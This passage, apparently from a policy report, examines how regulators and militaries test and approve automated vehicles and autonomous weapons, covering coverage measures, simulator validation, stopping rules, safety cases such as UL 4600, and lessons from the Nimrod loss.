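Manufacturers choose their own coverage measure, so they can pick one that gives flattering results. Suppose a company tests a car on a dry road and in light rain. If its list of weather conditions contains only "dry" and "rain", coverage is 100%. If the list divides rain into five intensities, the same two tests cover two conditions out of six, or 33%. An assessor learns very little from the percentage alone and has to review the list first.

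Definitions can also change what belongs on the list. In May 2026, experts working on the UN rules considered a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026), the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision.

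### Who checks the simulator and the safety case?

The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible, for example by using ISO/PAS 34506. Regulators assess whether the tools suit the claims they are used to support, and may also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

An authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of the rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let it run them in simulation, provided that they stay within what the simulator can do. This saves time, but an authority that uses the manufacturer's simulator could repeat the manufacturer's mistakes. If the simulator makes the brakes too strong, the car will stop in time in the authority's tests too. The authority would learn more by repeating a few of the tests that the car only narrowly passed in simulation on a test track.

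The authorities may have to start applying the rules without agreed guidance. The regulation could take effect at the end of January, but a document meant to help them apply the rules consistently is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Some governments wanted to finish the guidance sooner, but others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

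Mutual recognition creates another weakness. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's expertise requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the UK's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Other countries therefore rely on the granting authority's work. If authorities differ in how closely they examine a safety case, manufacturers will have a reason to apply to the least demanding one.

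In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments for a second phase of the rules. The amendments include harmonised audits of safety management and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would help when a power cut stops hundreds of cars at once.

### The European Union already approves driverless vehicles

The EU adopted Regulation 2022/1426 without waiting for the UN. Since 2022, it has applied to automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or travel between fixed points, and to automated valet parking. Manufacturers must document how they selected their scenarios and dealt with the hazards. The regulation also contains criteria for judging simulator results, and the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on how to do this.

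A national approval authority assesses the vehicle, or a technical service does so on its behalf. Technical services are specialist test organisations, and manufacturers generally pay them. Outside assessment is a stronger check than self-certification, but a test organisation that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard is easier to measure than the UN's, which is based on a competent and careful driver, because regulators can compare the crash rates of automated and manually driven taxis. It is probably also a lower standard, since the human drivers in the comparison include careless ones.

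Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to use a scheme that exempts driverless vehicles from some ordinary requirements, for up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. At that rate, a company with one model would need about three years to register as many cars as the 4,488 in Waymo's November 2026 recall. The limit therefore also restricts how many people a hidden software fault can endanger.

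The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows unlimited numbers of automated cars, but only for valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The tests are unusually concrete, such as placing an object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space, and checking that the car stops for it. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

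The regulation's method of choosing the test object is flawed. Testers use the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. If a system can detect a standing child but not a crawling one, the test object would be the size of the standing child, and the car would pass. The authority can ask for additional conditions and scenarios, so a good assessor could close this gap, but the basic tests don't require a smaller object.

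### Britain's three stages

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds national checks to technical approval. A vehicle first needs type approval, which covers its technical safety and would draw on Regulation 185. The government then decides whether to authorise it to drive itself on British roads. After that, a regulator monitors its safety and can take action against the companies responsible. The Act also provides for independent investigations of incidents.

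To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a June consultation paper from the Department for Transport, proposes principles for judging this. The Act requires the government to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. The government must also assess the self-driving fleet's performance each year.

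The proposed British standard is equivalent to a careful and competent driver, and no higher. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that could save lives. But its preferred standard is also hard to measure, which weakens the first argument. People in its public workshops described careful driving by how a driver behaves rather than by crash rates.

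Defining behaviours makes some tests easier. A simulator can check how much room a car gives a cyclist or whether it slows where its view is blocked. But no list of behaviours covers every situation, so regulators will also need the annual fleet data.

Much of this system does not exist yet. The department still has to consult on the authorisation process, and *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) notes that the government must also develop secondary legislation and guidance on operator licensing and in-use monitoring. On paper, Britain's outside checks are among the strongest described here, but nobody can yet judge how strict they will be in practice.

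### China and the United States

In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working group that the country's national regulation builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The government published its mandatory standard in July. More detail should leave manufacturers less freedom to choose convenient tests, but it may also encourage them to prepare for the required tests and give less attention to other hazards.

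American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need government approval before they sell a model. No federal rule requires a safety case, a risk analysis or a validated simulator for automated driving. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, but it usually acts after the vehicles are on the road. By then, as the previous section showed, a company may have put the same fault in thousands of cars.

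The vote in Geneva did not change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the global regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text. One obstacle is that American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

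Requiring safety cases would not be enough by itself. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The manufacturer would write the argument, choose the evidence and decide that it was good enough. Consumer Reports suggests that either NHTSA or independent experts should examine the safety case.

In September 2025, NHTSA announced three rulemakings to adapt existing standards to vehicles without manual controls, covering equipment such as gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights. These changes would remove requirements that make little sense without a driver, but would not establish how a company proves that its software drives safely. NHTSA has since begun a broader push for rules on the mishaps described in the previous section, but a proposal isn't binding until the agency makes it final.

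Federal oversight currently relies heavily on crash reports. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its reporting requirement for three years in a reduced form, which it said would lighten the burden and focus on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants companies to report their driverless mileage as well. Without mileage figures, ten crashes could mean one crash every 10,000 miles or one every million. The lack of this data has already prevented IIHS from comparing Waymo's rivals with human drivers.

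States provide a second check. California suspended Cruise's permits after the dragging accident and later banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would extend NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and is meant to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Uniform rules would make it easier for companies to operate across the country. But if Congress weakened the states' powers before NHTSA had a working system of its own, companies would face less outside checking than they do now.

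### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The treaty talks in Geneva have not produced any binding test requirements for autonomous weapons, and the EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. National policy therefore matters most. The American policy, Directive 3000.09, is one of the most detailed any government has published.

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed forces must verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

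The directive also requires new tests when the system changes, to check that its safety features still work. Such a test might have caught the software change that made Waymo's taxis drive past stopped school buses. The amount of evidence required depends partly on the consequences of an unintended attack, so testers must analyze the risk to determine it. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, provides a method for this.

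The directive doesn't specify how much of the testing may take place in simulation. For major weapons programmes, however, an American statute requires operational testing before full-rate production, and an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count. Pentagon policy also requires an official to accredit a simulator for its intended use, so the F-35 programme could not use its simulator until engineers had fixed it. On both points, the rules for large weapons are stricter than American rules for cars.

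Smaller weapons can fall outside the statute. Cheap drones may never be part of a major programme, even if the armed forces buy thousands of them and their software is as hard to test as a fighter jet's.

### Who can stop a weapon?

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, takes part in both reviews. Among other things, the officials check that the test plans or results are adequate and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

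Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden missile attacks. The Patriot appears to fit this description, although its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption is practical because such systems have been in service for decades and people may not have time to approve each shot. But a system with a long service record can still be unsafe when its surroundings change, as they did over Iraq.

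The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. A waiver is therefore most likely under wartime pressure, when testers have had the least time.

The reviewers are senior enough to stop a programme, but they work for the same department that is seeking the weapon. They don't have to publish their reasons or the test results. Congress has added some oversight through its annual defence laws. The law for fiscal 2024 requires the department to report changes to the directive, and the law for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A list of approved weapons is useful, but it doesn't show whether the tests were adequate. The directive is only a policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

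The Pentagon's strongest internal check on testing, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has become much smaller. Congress created the office in 1983 to review test plans for major programmes and report to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said the office had redundant functions and estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

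Each armed service still has its own operational testers, so the cut did not end testing. Duplicate reviews can also delay a weapon without making it safer. But the services want their new weapons, so an office that reports directly to Congress is better placed to disclose problems. The cut matters more for autonomous weapons because every large software update may need a new assessment, and half the staff can assess fewer updates.

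### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

Article 36 doesn't require a risk analysis or any particular test. It contains no rules on simulation, since governments agreed on it in 1977. The state that wants the weapon carries out the review and doesn't have to publish the result. Only a minority of member states are known to have a formal review procedure.

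A lawyer can't review an autonomous weapon properly without test data. The tank detector in an earlier example looked accurate in a balanced test but not in a district full of civilian vehicles. A reviewer who saw only the first result might approve the weapon for use in such districts too. The testers therefore need to report the mix of vehicles, the weather, the countermeasures and how they validated the simulator, so that the lawyer can limit the approval to conditions for which there is evidence.

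Software updates make it difficult to decide when to review a weapon. A new target library or a retrained detector can change which objects a drone attacks without changing how the drone looks. Article 36 covers new weapons but does not specify when an updated weapon counts as new. A government that reviews only the original version could follow its own procedure and still field software that no lawyer has examined.

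## Can a test programme be complete without an explicit risk analysis?

A test programme can be complete in at least three ways. The team may have run every test it planned, tested every hazard it identified, or gathered enough evidence to decide whether to deploy the system. These are easy to confuse. An engineer who reports that testing is complete may mean that all 40 cases with the parked van have run, while a manager may take this to mean that the car is ready for the street.

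A team can run all its planned tests without a risk analysis. But to test every identified hazard, it first has to identify the hazards, which is a large part of risk analysis. The disagreement is about whether the evidence can be good enough for a deployment decision if nobody has written down what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

### Coverage of what?

Test coverage is a fraction, so someone has to define the total. Li and colleagues note that testers typically measure coverage against a model of the possible choices. In ordinary software, testers can use the program itself as the model and count the share of its code that has run. The Department of Defense warns that this figure doesn't necessarily show whether a whole autonomous system was tested adequately. Tests on dry roads could run every line of a car's code without showing whether the car can stay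 on a wet road.

The completeness of a test programme for an autonomous system has to be judged against a list of situations in the outside world, and no list can include every difference between those situations. The list should include whether a school bus has extended its stop arm, but probably not the name of the school on its side. The stop arm matters because children may be crossing, so the decision to include it depends on a judgement about harm.

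According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), testers of self-driving cars have no meaningful coverage criteria, and manufacturers very often cite simulated miles instead. The paper argues that random testing can't provide sufficient evidence, even over very many miles. That seems too strong if the simulated miles match real traffic, because random runs can then give an upper limit for the overall failure rate. But a mileage figure doesn't show which situations the simulator left out.

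Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage measures which situations the team tried, not how often the car will fail in use.

Pass rates leave out severity as well. If one car scrapes a post and another hits a child, each in 1,000 of its million runs, both pass 99.9% of their tests. With the invented severities from the earlier table of four scenarios, the scrapes would amount to 0.001 deaths and the collisions to 100.

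### When can the team stop?

No finite number of tests can show that a car will never fail. Nolte and colleagues distinguish absolute notions of safety, which assume no risk at all, from relative ones, which include a criterion for acceptable risk. A team can finish testing only if it uses a relative notion. Zhao and colleagues say that the stopping rule should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. A team without such a limit will probably stop when it runs out of time or money.

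*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) assigns each hazard a provisional share of the total acceptable risk, much as the earlier table does. It adds that the shares may have to change as developers learn how well the system performs. For example, if hard braking uses only a small part of its share, the team could double the share for hidden cyclists. The cyclist scenario would then need 150,000 clean runs instead of 300,000, without increasing the total risk.

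The stopping rule also has to allow for errors in the simulator. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these samples give only 83% confidence. After engineers improve the simulator, it meets the requirement, and 50,000 further simulated runs put the near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

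That narrow range applies only to the simulator. If the simulator can be wrong by two percentage points, the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%, and more simulated runs would not reduce that uncertainty.

### A million clean runs and one missing situation

Suppose a car completes a million simulated runs without a failure, and each run represents a mile of driving. Nobody thought to include cables that hang low across the road after a storm. A car meets one every 100,000 miles, a rate chosen here for illustration. The car's overall failure rate is approximately

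$$r = r_{\text{tested}} + f\,p$$

where $r_{\text{tested}}$ is the failure rate from everything in the simulator, $f$ is how often the car meets a cable, and $p$ is the probability that it then fails.

By the rule of three, the million runs put $r_{\text{tested}}$ below three failures per million miles, but $p$ could still be anything from zero to one. If the car fails at every cable, it has ten more failures per million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about four crashes of all kinds per million miles. Even if only one cable failure in 100 killed somebody, the car would cause deaths at about nine times the American rate.

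Another nine million clean runs would lower the limit on $r_{\text{tested}}$ to 0.3 per million miles, but the cables could still add ten per million miles. Just 300 clean runs with realistic cables would put $p$ below 1% and the cables' contribution below 0.1 per million miles, but the team can only do these runs if it knows to include cables in the simulator.

If the car had driven a million miles on real roads instead, it would have met about ten cables, whether or not anyone had thought of them. If it failed at every cable, its chance of a clean record would be only about 1 in 22,000. Real driving can therefore reveal a hazard that nobody has listed, although a car that fails at one cable in ten would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance.

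### Can a good record replace a list of hazards?

The best argument for doing without a risk analysis is that people care about the harm a car does, not the paperwork behind it. Waymo's fleet has driven 271 million miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) includes crashes regardless of fault, so the comparison doesn't depend on how blame is assigned. At the rate assumed above, the fleet would also have encountered about 2,700 hanging cables over that distance.

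Another advantage of ordinary driving is that it is most likely to reveal the defects that cause failures most often. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. A team that searches for unusual scenarios might fix many such defects but barely improve safety.

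Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to show that neither random driving nor chosen scenarios always works better. The table applies their reasoning to two invented defects and 10,000 tests. The tests either follow the frequencies of real traffic or give 100 tests to each of 100 kinds of situation:

| | Defect in a rare situation | Defect in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| How much of driving the situation makes up | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 |
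| How often the car fails in it | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that random tests find the defect | 0.5% | 86% |
| Chance that evenly divided tests find it | 99.4% | 10% |

The defect in the common situation causes 400 times as many failures, and the evenly divided tests will probably miss it. This is a reason not to divide tests evenly, but it isn't a reason to reject risk analysis, because a team that had estimated the frequencies could give the common situation more tests and still keep some for the rare one.

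A large driving record is most convincing when a city is deciding whether to let an established taxi service continue on the same streets. If the service has had far fewer injuries over many millions of miles, the city could reasonably approve it without reviewing a list of hazards. The record is less useful for a new city, because results can differ between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Los Angeles was 71% below the human rate, about twice the reduction in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A company also can't use a driverless record to justify its first driverless trips, because it doesn't have one yet.

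Testers also have to decide which outcomes to count. Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses, but its low crash rate did not reflect this because the violations caused no known collisions. If testers count only crashes, they treat a near miss with a child as harmless, which is a judgement about risk even if nobody writes it down.

Waymo analyses hazards using several of the methods described earlier, so its record is not evidence that a company can build a safe car without such analysis. Outsiders may be able to judge how safe the cars are without seeing the analyses, but the analyses may have helped make them safe.

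### Could a fixed test be enough?

A fixed test from an independent body could also substitute for an explicit risk analysis. People get a driving licence after a short test, and the examiner doesn't analyse the hazards each learner poses. This works tolerably well because examiners know a lot about how human ability carries over from one situation to another. For example, a driver who can cross a busy junction can almost certainly cross a quiet one.

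Automated cars don't always have this consistency. Most of the driving systems Li and colleagues tested sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one. A car can also pass for the wrong reason. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a green light and drives through without changing speed. A car that obeys traffic lights would do that, but so would one that ignores them. The tester would learn more by turning the light red while the car still has room to stop.

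Developers can also tune a car to a test whose contents they know. Changing the details each time helps, but the examiner still needs to know which details matter. Whoever writes the test therefore has to analyse the risks, even if the developer doesn't.

A fixed test is most promising for a narrow task such as automated valet parking, because the low speed limits the harm from anything the test leaves out. Even there, the test's value depends on which obstacle is chosen, as the EU's rules showed.

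### Why these arguments rarely work for weapons

Testers seldom have much data on how a weapon performs in the conditions that matter. As the earlier example of the drone and the decoys showed, a low error rate can become useless as evidence once an enemy changes tactics.

A related weakness of fixed tests is that an enemy who learns what they contain can look for situations they leave out. Keeping the tests secret makes this harder, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a pass means much. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that no single method of testing can provide sufficient evidence, and recommends combining several methods in one argument about whether the system is safe and effective.

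Relying on a record is easier to justify for a weapon with a simple job in unchanging surroundings, such as a ship's gun that fires only at fast incoming missiles over open sea. But a long record can make people stop looking for hazards. In September 2006, a British Nimrod, a piloted reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Throughout that time, leaking fuel could have reached a hot pipe.

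### Risk analysis is never complete either

A list of hazards can leave out the cable, just as a simulator can. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that anything physically possible can happen in reality, so any division of situations into relevant and irrelevant is inherently wrong. It says that engineers can identify typical motorway conditions with high confidence, but that unknown situations are much more likely in city traffic.

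Asking more experts helps only up to a point. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reviews ways to generate scenarios for the hazards covered by ISO 21448, which arise when nothing has broken. According to the review, scenarios written by experts can't go beyond human knowledge, and people can't write them on a large scale. The review also describes checking whether a set of scenarios covers everything as infeasible, because there are too many possibilities.

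Most omissions are harmless. A team can ignore meteorites, because even if a car failed every time it met one, that would add almost nothing to the total risk. But small omissions can add up. If a team leaves out 100 situations, each of which a car meets once in 100 million miles, the car will meet one of them about once in a million miles.

This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have listed every hazard, but a list is still worth making because other people can check it. If the team has written down 200 hazards, an electricity company or a firefighter can read the list and notice that cables are missing. Nobody else can check a list that exists only in people's heads, and it may never influence the software, as happened with what Uber's trainers knew about jaywalkers.

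### Can monitoring catch what was missed?

If neither the tests nor the list can be complete, some hazards will first appear on public roads. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 deals with this. Because nobody can fully verify in a laboratory how an automated car will behave in an open environment, the regulation limits where the car may drive, requires tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of the mechanisms of its parts, and relies more on road tests and surveillance after the car is on the market.

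Eriksson concludes that type approval "never resolves the uncertainties and risks". Regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after deployment, so the public become subjects in an expanding experiment.

Many supporters of the new rules would accept much of this description and still defend the approach. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, says the "true test" will come from operational experience. It calls on authorities to monitor the cars closely and change the rules as evidence accumulates.

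Monitoring is unavoidable, since no approval process could remove every doubt in advance. The harm done before a fault is fixed depends largely on the size of the fleet. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet about 40 hanging cables a week. After its first known school bus violation, Waymo took eight weeks to update every car. At that pace, a fleet that failed at every cable would have about 320 failures before the fix. If one failure in 100 were fatal, about three people would die. A starting fleet of 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would meet only about eight cables in the same eight weeks.

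A company should therefore start small, but to decide how small, it needs some idea of how bad an unexpected failure could be. It can tolerate a few such failures from a delivery robot that moves at walking pace, but the same number from a lorry on a motorway could kill many people.

The company also has to notice the failures. If a car snagged a cable, pulled it lower and drove on undamaged, its crash record would show nothing, even if a motorcyclist hit the cable an hour later. Cooperation between authorities can also be weak. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from a European road-safety group, criticises fragmented national oversight and limited data sharing. It calls for an EU agency that would collect data, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings.

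Monitoring is a much weaker safeguard for weapons. After an attack, the evidence may be in enemy territory or under rubble, so commanders may never learn that the target was a civilian lorry. A weapon may also spend years on quiet patrols before it enters a major battle, and thousands of copies could then make the same mistake within hours.

### How a safety case connects hazards, tests and doubts

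A safety case is meant to put the list of hazards, the test results and the remaining doubts into one argument. UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes its approach as "claim-based": it prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis and testing, but not a particular technology. The table shows what one small part of a safety case might contain for the hanging cables:

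| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Cables cause fewer than one failure per 10 million miles |
| Evidence about frequency | The fleet meets a cable once per 100,000 miles |
| Evidence from tests | The car passes 300 simulated runs with cables |
| Doubt | The simulated lidar may detect thin cables too easily |
| Response to the doubt | Engineers hang real cables across a test track |
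| Remaining doubt | Cables may be far more common after a severe storm |
| Safeguard | The company keeps its cars off the road after such storms |

The doubt matters as much as the test results. If the real car misses one cable in 20 on the track, its failure rate with cables is about 5%, and cables would cause about five failures per 10 million miles instead of one. The 300 simulated passes would no longer support the claim, because the track tests would have shown that the simulator was too easy.

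Engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, meaning anything that could undermine a claim in the safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes earlier researchers who recommend searching systematically for defeaters to counteract confirmation bias. A team that has built a car will tend to notice evidence that it is safe, so it helps to assign someone to argue that it isn't. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls for a standard way to document these doubts and the reasoning behind them. It warns that without one, companies may game an audit and project false confidence.

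According to UL, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard while one accepts ten times as many deaths per mile as the other. The standard makes the choice of acceptable risk easier to see, but a regulator or the company still has to make it.

UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600* describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add topics to its lists. For example, if storms bring down cables where a team's cars will drive, the team still has to think of that hazard after working through every suggested topic.

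Outside checking can be limited too. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a company uses a self-audit and an independent assessment to show that it conforms to the standard, but the independent assessor may be one of its own employees. An employee may know the system better than an outsider would, but also has more to lose by rejecting the safety case.

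### When the safety case becomes paperwork

The Nimrod had a safety case, but it missed the risk of the fire. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review, told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the military's system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years over it. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

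When officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session, 40% of the risks were still open or lacked proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Fuel pipes ran close to very hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression system. The hazard was obvious, and the safety case was the best opportunity to deal with it.

Haddon-Cave found that people writing military safety cases often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. The earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar complaints, including that auditors checked the paperwork but not what was happening in practice.

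The Nimrod is therefore a warning to both sides. People relied on a 30-year flying record, and they also had an explicit risk analysis. The record seems to have made the analysis worse, because the analysts assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to make clear that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For a driverless taxi, those people would include the remote assistants and the crews who recover stranded cars.

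That advice may be hard to follow under a standard as long as UL 4600, whose current edition has 291 pages (UL, 2023). A long safety case can still be useful if engineers act on it. In the cable example, the safety case led to 300 new simulations, a track test and a rule about storms. If a safety case has never led to a new test, a design change or a limit on where the system may operate, an assessor should suspect that nobody has used it to look for danger.
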